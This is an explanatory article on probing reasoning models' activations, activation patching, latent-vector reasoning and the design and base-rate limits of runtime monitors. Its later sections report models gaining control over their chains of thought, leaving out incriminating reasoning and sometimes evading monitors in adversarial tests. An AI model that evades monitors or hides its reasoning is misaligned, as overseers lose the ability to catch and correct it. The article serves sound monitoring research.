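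A state space is easiest to define when a program can check the output. There are endless ways to write a sorting program, but only 1,024 patterns of passes and failures on ten tests. A proof checker returns only two results. Both checks give an open-ended task a finite list of outcomes without anyone having to compare meanings. These outcomes don't fully describe the output, because a program that passes all ten tests may still be unreadable or contain a fault that no test covers.

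An essay has no such checker, but its readers may care about only a few of its properties. A teacher might ask whether the essay's conclusion will be for the proposal, against it or undecided, and ignore all other differences. The teacher can then estimate the distribution over these three outcomes, compare prefixes and look for the step where the essay took a side. To ask whether the essay will contain an invented source, the teacher would need different outcomes and new labels for the same continuations. Two prefixes in the same state for the first question may be in different states for the second.

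## How can we tell what a measurement is tracking?

Suppose the teacher trains a probe to predict which side an essay will take, and its AUROC is 0.8. The probe may have found the model's plan for the essay. It may also have found only the topic, if the model nearly always argues for some proposals and against others. The AUROC can't distinguish these cases. Three questions help with any measure of a model's state:

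- Does it predict better than what one can get without activations, such as the text, the length of the trace or the difficulty of the question?
- Does it measure the quantity it is named after, or something that often accompanies that quantity?
- Does the model use the information, or can only the researcher read it?

### A baseline without activations

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. They generated 144,000 traces per model on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems and split the data by problem. Their "confidence probe" is a small transformer that takes the activations from one token of each step and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

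They compared it with two classifiers that received only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retracted earlier work, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were:

| AUROC for a right final answer | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Text features, decision trees | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 |

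Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided to credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. The confidence probe's lead was about 0.04 for both models, which is too large to be chance but below the threshold. If logistic regression had been the only baseline they tried, the lead would have been 0.06 and 0.07, and the probe would have passed. The result of such a comparison therefore depends on how much effort goes into the baseline. Eleven simple features summarize only part of a long trace, and a language model trained on the full text might do better.

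Adding the probe's score to these features raised the AUROC by about 0.04. But when the researchers removed the part of the score that they could predict from five simple variables, including trace length and problem difficulty, the probe's own AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

A correctness score puts all wrong answers in one category, although they call for different responses. A stronger model might help if the problem is too hard, while another attempt might be enough if the model was unlucky. If one step ruined the trace, one could go back to just before that step.

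To separate these cases, Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to estimate the continuation value V at the start and after about every second step. They then defined the best reachable value at step t as

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t,

the highest continuation value at step t or any later step of the same trace. This gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, V* is at most 0.1 from the start.
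- In a single-step failure, V* starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or below. The first step where this happens is the unrecoverable step.
- In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, although the answer is wrong.

Suppose the value is 0.6 before any reasoning and 0.3, 0.05, 0.4, 0.02 and 0 after each of the first five steps. The fourth step is the unrecoverable one. The drop to 0.05 at the second step doesn't count because the value rose to 0.4 at the third.

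For the larger model, about 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were single-step failures and 9% were near misses. In single-step failures, the best reachable value was usually low just before the unrecoverable step, so many of these traces were already close to failing rather than collapsing suddenly.

The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if the confidence probe gave it a score of at least 0.5 at the final step:

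| Share of wrong traces missed | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failures | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses | 49% | 47% |

The probe missed most failures even though it was well calibrated. Only about 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong, so most calibrated scores lie above 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.5 accepts every wrong trace that scores above it.

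Single-step failures occur on different problems from near misses, and this alone might make them harder to detect. After the researchers controlled for trace length, difficulty, answer position and starting value, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained for the larger model and 3.7 points for the smaller one. The gap for the smaller model is below the 8 points they had set as the smallest difference worth counting. They didn't measure which failures the text features missed, so this pattern may not be specific to activations.

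### Two probes with opposite rankings

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a "combined probe" on activations from the same layers and tokens. Its target was again the final result for correct traces, but for wrong traces it was the share of rollouts from each prefix that ended correctly.

For the larger model, the confidence probe scored a randomly chosen single-step failure above a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76. For the combined probe, this probability was 0.40, so that probe usually scored the near miss higher. The smaller model showed the same reversal, with probabilities of 0.67 for the confidence probe and 0.36 for the combined probe.

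Reading each score as "the model's confidence" would lead to opposite conclusions about which failures the model was more confident in. The combined probe's order probably follows from its training target, because a near miss by definition has some successful rollouts near the end. But the two probes also differed in their attention pattern, training schedule and weighting of steps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the labels contributed.

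A probe can also rank traces well while estimating its target badly. One "value probe" was trained only on rollouts from traces that were recoverable at the start. It separated near misses from single-step failures with an AUROC of 0.91, but its estimates of the continuation value at individual steps were worse on average than always predicting zero.

### Finding the unrecoverable step

To test whether probes could locate the unrecoverable step, Subhnil and colleagues compared them with a rule that uses only the number of steps L:

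predicted step = round(f × (L − 1)).

The fraction f was chosen using traces from other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. The rule works fairly well because the unrecoverable step tends to come late. Its median position is 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

A "pointer probe" received the complete trace and had been trained on the location of the step. The researchers tested it only on the smaller model. For the larger model, they used the value probe and took the first step after which its predicted values stayed at or below 0.1. The table gives the share of predictions within two steps of the labelled one:

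| Model and probe | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, pointer probe | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 billion weights, value probe | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe did not beat the rule in any of the ten training runs. An average of five pointer probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points with one weighting of the training data, but had no clear lead with the other. The activations may therefore contain some information about the step that the trace's length does not provide, though no single probe extracted enough of it to be useful.

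Monitoring a model while it is still writing is also difficult because the prefix may not determine whether the current step is unrecoverable. Suppose two traces on the train problem share a prefix that ends with the wrong time, 16:45, and has a continuation value of 0.08. In one, the model gives this answer and stops, so the error is the unrecoverable step. In the other, the model begins a check and the value rises to 0.4, but a mistake in the check lowers it to 0.02, so that mistake is the unrecoverable step. No probe could tell the two traces apart at the shared prefix, because their activations there are the same.

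Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a function of the prefix s_t can give V*_t exactly only if Var(V*_t | s_t) = 0, meaning that every wrong trace continuing from this prefix has the same best reachable value. They didn't measure how often this holds. The result can't explain the pointer probe's failure, because that probe had the complete trace.

Noisy labels may explain more of it. If the true continuation value at a prefix is 0.2, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, which makes the prefix look unrecoverable. The researchers labelled 815 single-step failures twice, using different numbers of rollouts, and 84 of them received a different failure type the second time. They consider this noise the most important limit on the result.

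Another flaw is that, for about half of the traces, the activation meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. They also let each rollout run for only 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could have about 16,000, so some problems may count as capability gaps only because the rollouts ran out of tokens. The tests covered one family of models on hard mathematics, so other probes or tasks could give better results.

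### How difficulty can imitate a reading of the state

A probe can predict errors by detecting which questions are hard, even if it detects nothing about how the model is handling them. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show how easy this is to overlook in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They wanted to use the semantic entropy of a small model's sampled answers to decide when to pass a question to a larger model.

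On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. But a difficulty score, based on the number of digits and operations in the question, reached 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy reached 0.871 and the difficulty score only 0.649. Without the difficulty score for comparison, the entropy results would look equally good on both sets.

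The comparison depends on how well one measures difficulty. For GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues counted the calculations in the reference solution. They treat this as a demanding baseline, because the count comes from a solution the small model doesn't have. But a problem with two calculations can be harder than one with five, so a better measure of difficulty might narrow the gap.

A simple ranking by difficulty can also miss how difficulty relates to the target. Passing a question to the large model helps only if the small model fails and the large one succeeds. This is most common for questions of medium difficulty, since both models solve the easy ones and fail the hardest. The researchers therefore recommend also scoring each question by how often the target occurs among other questions of similar difficulty, and using the better of the two baselines.

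The result for semantic entropy also depended on the prediction target. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.871 for predicting that the small model would fail, but 0.734 for predicting that passing the question on would help. A signal that is good at finding errors may be worse at finding those that a particular intervention can fix.

### Comparing answers to the same question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested for difficulty in more detail using Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. For each question, the model had to use given facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

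Kirin's probe received activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in traces that had not yet stated an answer. On one set of questions, it predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the written tokens. However, prompt length and the number of rule applications needed reached 0.686 by themselves.

Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline. The table gives the AUROC across all questions and, for pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, how often the right one had the higher score:

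| Predictor | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the activations improved the baseline by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain may be zero. Within a question, they did much better than the baseline.

A small example shows why the two comparisons can differ so much. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in four of ten. Give every attempt at the easy question a score of 1 and every attempt at the hard one a score of 0. This score has an AUROC of 0.77 across both questions, counting ties as half, even though it depends only on which question was asked. Within each question, all attempts tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Comparing attempts within a question removes the effect of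 difficulty without having to measure it.

This comparison can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it excludes problems the model always fails, which include many of Subhnil and colleagues' capability gaps. Kirin's 74% comes from 73 pairs on 43 questions, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%.

Even a result from comparing answers to the same question can have a mundane explanation. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the right answer did in its own. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came first, but in only 52% of the others, so it may be detecting that the model is about to answer too quickly. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75% on the 73 pairs, so the activations had no advantage over the text here either.

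It is also unclear whether the result holds for other questions or models. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% on the logic questions with a related model. Neither figure was clearly different from chance.

Kirin corrected earlier versions of the study, which had described one test as taking place before the answer because it cut the text at a line that began "FINAL ANSWER". A later check found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion above that line, so the probe could have been recognising a finished answer. In another test, only 61% of answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. Doubling the limit raised this to 94%, so many of the answers labelled "wrong" had run out of space.

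### Moving an activation into another run

Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is available. To find out whether it can affect the output, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. Suppose a model answers 16:45 when told to solve the train problem without writing any steps. The test then works as follows:

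1. The model solves the problem with written reasoning, and a program saves the activation h_i at one layer for each token i.
2. The model receives the same problem with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. At the last token of this prompt, the program replaces the activation z at the same layer with one of the saved activations, z ← h_i.
4. The model continues from there without further changes, and the program checks its answer.

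In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this on 25 reasoning tasks, one token at a time. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer. About 96% of questions had at least one activation that led to the right answer.

The averages are less impressive when compared with the unpatched runs, in which the models answered 46% and 52% of the questions correctly. A typical patch therefore made the answer worse. On yes-or-no questions, a patch that merely disturbs the model can produce the right answer by luck. The GSM8K results are easier to interpret because the answers are numbers, which the models rarely got right without reasoning. On GSM8K, 26% of Llama's patches and 30% of Qwen's succeeded, compared with 9% and 20% of the unpatched runs.

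*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, looked more closely at GSM8K. It found at least one successful patch for over 99% of questions, including most of those where the written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. But the researchers tried about half the layers at every token, or over 2,000 attempts for a typical question. When they replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer.

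### What a patch can show

A successful patch shows that inserting an activation into that run can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the activation contained the answer. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning after a patch, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Activations from the first quarter of the chain worked most often, but the model had to write more text after the patch. Many of these activations may have restarted the model's written reasoning instead of supplying the answer.

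Success also doesn't show that the original run depended on that activation. Testing this requires changing the activation in that run and seeing whether the answer changes, as Kudo and colleagues did in their arithmetic experiment. Even then, an unchanged answer could mean that other tokens carried the same information.

A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one. The activation may lack the information, or the information may be spread over several tokens. It may also be in a form that works only alongside the rest of the original text. The patch might also work if the model could generate more tokens. One failure therefore shows only that this activation wasn't enough where it was inserted, under these conditions.

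Mehrafarin and Konstas also combined each question's successful and failed activations into a direction, and turned the activation of the direct prompt towards it. This raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with written reasoning. But they had used the correct answers to sort the activations, so on a yes-or-no question the direction could simply push the model towards the right answer. The gain disappeared when they averaged the directions over a task or predicted the direction from the prompt alone. The experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that the model could find them without the answer.

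We may be able to read a property from a model's activations without being able to change its behaviour through that property, and vice versa. Kirin tried to improve Ouro-RLTT's answers by pushing its activations along directions taken from probes, but every attempt failed. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since the probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses. Conversely, Subhnil and colleagues cite experiments by Nadaf in which vectors changed a model's output in several cases where none of the tested probes could read the answer from the model's activations.

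### A checklist for a new measure

- Compare it with the best text classifier you can train on the same labels, and with a rule based only on length.
- Add question difficulty to the baseline, and compare right and wrong answers to the same question.
- Keep all traces of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data.
- Check whether the text already states the answer and whether a token limit has produced some of the "wrong" labels.
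- Report how many failures of each kind it misses, as well as its AUROC.
- Train a second probe with a different target before naming what the first one measures.
- For patching, report the share of all attempts that succeed, next to results for the unpatched run and for random vectors of the same length.
- Before claiming that the model uses an activation, change that activation in the original run.

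## Can these measurements monitor a model as it runs?

To monitor a running model with a measure that passes these checks, an operator also needs a threshold, a rule for combining readings over a long trace, a limit on compute and a plan for responding to alarms.

### From a score to an alarm

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to update a company's software, and a probe scores each step for signs that the agent is about to do something its user hasn't allowed. The operator can set the alarm threshold by running the probe on harmless traces and choosing a score that few of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more bad traces but produces more false alarms.

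The operator then must decide how to combine 200 scores. If one high score triggers an alarm, the monitor can catch a brief signal, but a single mistaken score will also trigger it. Averaging over the trace removes isolated mistakes but also hides any signal that lasts only two or three steps. Requiring several high scores in a row is a compromise. Scalena and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used a probe to stop reasoning early. Waiting for five signals in a row preserved more accuracy but saved fewer tokens.

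An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions automated safeguards and human review as possible responses. The choice of response determines how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, but one that stops an agent halfway through a software update may break something.

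How long a monitor can take also depends on the response it supports. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm. Such a monitor has to finish before the action runs, while one that helps investigators after an incident can take much longer.

### What each measurement costs

Take a trace of 10,000 tokens in 200 steps of 50 tokens each, written by a model with 8 billion weights and activations of 4,096 numbers. The following estimates assume that the text monitor and the verbaliser are about as large as the model, and that each rollout is as long as the rest of the original trace:

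| Measurement | Extra work for this trace | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at every token | 41 million multiplications | The activations, and labelled traces for training |
| Text monitor, one reading | 10,000 tokens to read and a short verdict to write | The full written reasoning |
| Verbaliser, one description per step | 100,000 tokens to write | The activations, and a verbaliser trained for this model |
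| Ten rollouts per step | About 10 million tokens to write | The full prefix, and a way to restart the model from it |

The model needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or 8 billion. The probe therefore needs about 0.5% as many multiplications for the entire trace as the model needs for one token. The rollouts take about a thousand times as much computation as writing the trace. They are also awkward to use with agents, because each continuation might send another email or delete another file unless the operator simulates the agent's surroundings.

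The amount of compute the text monitor needs depends on how often it gives a verdict. If it rereads the whole prefix after each of the 200 steps, it processes about a million tokens instead of 10,000. Storing its keys and values between steps avoids most of this repetition. A smaller monitor needs even less compute, but may interpret the text less accurately.

Access limits the choice of method as much as cost does. Developers can use all four methods on their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model. Customers of a closed model usually cannot see its activations and may receive only a summary of its reasoning, but they can still monitor the agent's actions.

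### Why most alarms are false

Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, and this makes even a good monitor's alarms hard to trust. Let π be the share of traces that are bad, d the share of bad traces that set off the alarm, and f the share of harmless traces that do. Then

share of alarms that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Suppose 1 trace in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 90% of bad traces and 1% of harmless ones. In a million traces, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

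The usual scores don't reveal this problem. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's code for g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. The monitor in this example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 out of 1, however rare the bad traces were. AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad traces are either.

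For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless traces. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless traces, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate of one in 11,000, the operator would therefore need at least 33,000 harmless traces that resemble real use.

Published probes are usually tested under much easier conditions than they would face in deployment. The trajectory probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught about 40% of harmful responses that followed harmless-looking reasoning, at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, if such responses occurred once in 10,000 traces, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

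Adding a second monitor can increase the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a probe that uses little compute screens all million traces and passes its 10,089 alarms to a text monitor, which also detects 90% of the bad traces it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 81 bad traces and 100 harmless ones remain, so 45% of the final alarms are correct. The text monitor uses more compute per trace, but it processes only about 1% of the traces.

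The two monitors' errors may not be independent, though. Both might flag the same harmless requests, such as a security engineer's request to test a password system, and the second monitor would then remove fewer false alarms than calculated. The pair also misses every bad trace that the first monitor misses, because those traces never reach the second.

### Many readings in one trace

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless trace of 200 steps is

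1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 0.18.

The monitor judges 99.9% of the steps in harmless traces correctly, but it still flags 18% of harmless traces with 200 steps and 86% of those with 2,000. To flag only 1% of harmless 200-step traces, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per step.

Errors at neighbouring steps aren't usually independent, because their activations and text are similar. If all the errors fell in a few unusual traces, the monitor would flag far fewer than 18% of traces. The operator can avoid guessing by recording the highest score in each harmless trace and choosing a threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed. They have to repeat this for longer traces, because more steps give more chances for a high score.

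Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce the 18% to about 0.02% if errors were independent. The actual reduction will be smaller, because whatever causes a probe's error at one step is often still present at the next. The rule also misses any bad action that the model prepares in a single step.

### Monitors in use

The monitors that AI companies describe in most detail work on text and actions. Taylor and colleagues say it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI has a similar system for internal use, where the monitors receive complete traces, including the chain of thought.

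There are fewer public examples of activation probes in deployed systems. Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had informed the deployment of misuse probes in Gemini. Such probes are meant to detect users who want help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Success at this doesn't show that probes can detect when the model itself has an unauthorised plan.

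OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring when it released Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs. Like Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with verbalisers, this work assesses models under development and does not check every user's session.

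### What makes models write less

Text monitors depend on the model writing down something relevant. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, studies how different stages of development affect this. It uses two proxies, meaning quantities that are easier to measure than monitorability and that should be related to it:

- No-CoT capability is how well a model can reason without writing a chain of thought. A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to show its work to a monitor.
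- CoT controllability is how well a model can change its chain of thought on request. A typical test from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* is to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning.

The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text, were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but takes them together as evidence that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more capable.

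The first finding matters because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. A company could keep the ordinary transformer architecture and produce a model that needs to write less just by making it better at predicting text. This weakens the "necessity" argument for monitoring, because a better model can do more calculations in a single pass.

The proxies measure a model's ability to change its reasoning when asked, so they don't show what it does when nobody asks. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past monitors. High controllability is therefore a reason to retest a monitor, but it doesn't prove that the monitor has stopped working.

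The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability also seems to depend on the model or the training. In a study that The Decoder covered in March 2026, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced controllability more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded at the time that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring, but said continued evaluation would be important. According to the November study, reinforcement learning can also increase controllability.

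### The decline measured for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own safety overview says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express gives the figures for controllability from OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's tests. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed instructions to modify their reasoning this often:

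| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These numbers are not comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, because that test used chains of 10,000 characters, and control generally gets harder as chains get longer. The chains in the table, however, are all the same length, and the table shows a very large increase.

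Astra is also better than other models at reasoning without a chain of thought. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task silently were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the next-best model solved half the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%, and if it solved 10%, Astra would solve about 49%.

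In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at this in some tests. OpenAI stresses that its findings for Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It says that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

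A drop in the number of flags doesn't by itself show whether the model misbehaves less or the monitor misses more misbehavior. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, but the monitor's detection rate had fallen from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve. OpenAI has other evaluations that support its claim of better alignment, so a less effective monitor probably isn't the full explanation.

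### Layers that run more than once

Part of the debate about Astra concerns its architecture. A looped transformer, or a model with recurrent depth, sends each token's vector through some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token:

h^(r+1) = F(h^(r)),  r = 0, 1, …, R − 1.

F is the repeated block of layers, h^(r) is the vector after r passes, and R is the number of passes. Understanding AI gives the example of a model with 100 layers that run twice. Such a model might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory for its weights. It can also carry out a longer series of dependent operations before it produces any output.

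The claim that Astra works this way comes from press reports and OpenAI's reply to them. The news outlet The Information first reported the design in the week of the model's release, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention the design, but Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers responded to the report that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

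According to Understanding AI, Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This suggests that Astra's looping is modest, but it gives only an upper limit relative to GPT-4 and doesn't show which layers repeat or how often.

OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought and has measured the model's control over chains of around 1,000 tokens, so Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer can't be right for Astra. Understanding AI's account fits better. It reports that Astra can often answer easier problems directly but still writes a chain for harder ones, though a shorter one that may be harder to interpret.

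Some critics worry less about the amount of looping in Astra than about where it could lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The November study partly supports both views, because it found that both pretraining and architecture affect reasoning without a chain of thought. It isn't clear from the study's summary which effect was larger.

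### Reasoning in vectors

Looping still ends with a token, but a more radical design skips tokens during part of the reasoning. The model feeds a vector it has just computed back in as its next input, without converting it to a word, and may do this several times before it writes the answer.

A vector can carry much more information from one step to the next than a token can. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, although a model won't use all of them. In the train problem, the token "35" rules out every other result of the conversion, while a vector could keep some weight on "55" for a later check.

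CODI, short for Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation, is one such method that trains a single model in two modes. As teacher, the model writes out its reasoning and then the answer. As student, it computes a fixed number of vectors in place of the written steps. Training teaches the student to give the right answer and to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer.

### Which intermediate values researchers could read

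Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on arithmetic problems where every intermediate value is known. The default model had three layers and computed six vectors before its answer. Each problem gives a list of numbers x_1, x_2, …, and the model has to apply the same rule to each in turn:

s_1 = x_1,  s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50).

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, so the intermediate value s_2 is 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

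On these problems with two updates, the researchers could read s_2 from all six vectors. The logit lens gave the correct value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and a linear probe's confidence approached 1. The last input, x_3, wasn't readable in these vectors. It went almost directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with s_2.

They then tested whether the model used these vectors. When they prevented the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. In another experiment, they gave the model a wrong x_2 and replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a correct run. Replacing the activation at the marker that opens the vector reasoning could restore accuracy to 100%. Replacing it at the first vector restored about 80%, and replacing it at the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Replacing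 it at later vectors restored nothing.

A probe can therefore read s_2 correctly at the end of the sequence, where correcting it no longer changes the answer. This doesn't show that the later vectors are unused, because the wrong value may already have affected the answer through the earlier ones.

In problems with three updates, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably, and this was still true with 31 updates. Giving the model as many as 20 vectors didn't make the earlier values readable.

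### When the whole record disappeared

The result also depended on the divisor. When it was a prime such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped sharply on long problems, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past the answer depends on. When the divisor is 50, multiplying by 10 gives many earlier values the same remainder. If the previous value is 3, the next is 10 × 3 + 1 = 31. If it is 8, the calculation gives 81, which also leaves a remainder of 31, so the later steps don't depend on whether the earlier value was 3 or 8. When the divisor is 41, the same two values lead to different remainders, 31 and 40.

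Multiplying by x merges values in groups of d, where d is the largest number that divides both x and the divisor. For divisor 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers share a factor with 50 and therefore merge values. A long problem will nearly always have such an update near the end, so the model can often predict the answer from a rough summary of the past and the last few inputs. With a prime divisor, no multiplier merges values, so the answer still depends on the full history.

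The same pattern appeared on a second set of problems, built from lookup tables that either merged values or kept them apart, so the result is less likely to be specific to division. But the tasks are artificial, the models are tiny, and other latent designs may behave differently.

For a monitor, the missing values on problems with divisor 50 are ambiguous. The model may have computed them in a form that the probe and the lens can't read, or it may have reached the answer without computing them. On a real task, where no one knows the correct intermediate values, there would be even less evidence to decide between these explanations.

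### Does the visible text still determine the state?

Latent reasoning makes the text less informative to a reader, but the model's exact state can sometimes still be recovered. CODI computes its latent vectors deterministically from the prompt and the weights, so someone who has both can rerun the model and recover every vector, just as they can with the activations of an ordinary transformer.

MarCos, an experimental design by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, is different because it makes random choices inside the vector reasoning. Write z_k for the group of vectors that represents the k-th thought, and H for the vectors computed from the question. The model draws random numbers R_k and uses them to compute the next thought:

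R_k ~ N(μ_k, σ_k),  z_k = Think(z_(k−1), H, R_k).

N is a normal distribution whose mean and spread the model predicts from z_(k−1) and H. Two runs on the same question can reach different thoughts even when they write the same words. To reconstruct a run, an observer needs a record of the random numbers or the vectors.

A separate part of MarCos can translate each thought into a sentence, but changing or deleting that sentence wouldn't affect the rest of the reasoning. The written steps therefore report the reasoning without serving as working memory, which removes one of the main reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. On school mathematics, MarCos's accuracy was similar to or better than that of an ordinary written chain, and it ran up to 15.7 times as fast, which gives developers a practical reason to pursue such designs.

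| Design | Do the prompt, visible text and weights determine the state? | What a reader sees of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Yes | The written steps |
| Repeated layers | Yes, if the number of repeats involves no random choice | The written steps, possibly fewer |
| Vectors fed back without random choices (CODI) | Yes | Nothing between the question and the answer |
| Vectors fed back with random choices (MarCos) | No | Optional sentences that the model doesn't use |

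### Can activations make up for less legible text?

These measurements could plausibly monitor a model as it runs. In latent reasoning, the model doesn't write out its steps, but it still has to compute them in vectors that the developer can record. Liang and Pan read the intermediate values that a model computed for short problems but never wrote, and Gurnee and colleagues did the same for silent arithmetic in Claude. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every token. OpenAI sees the decline in Astra's monitorability as a reason to develop auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

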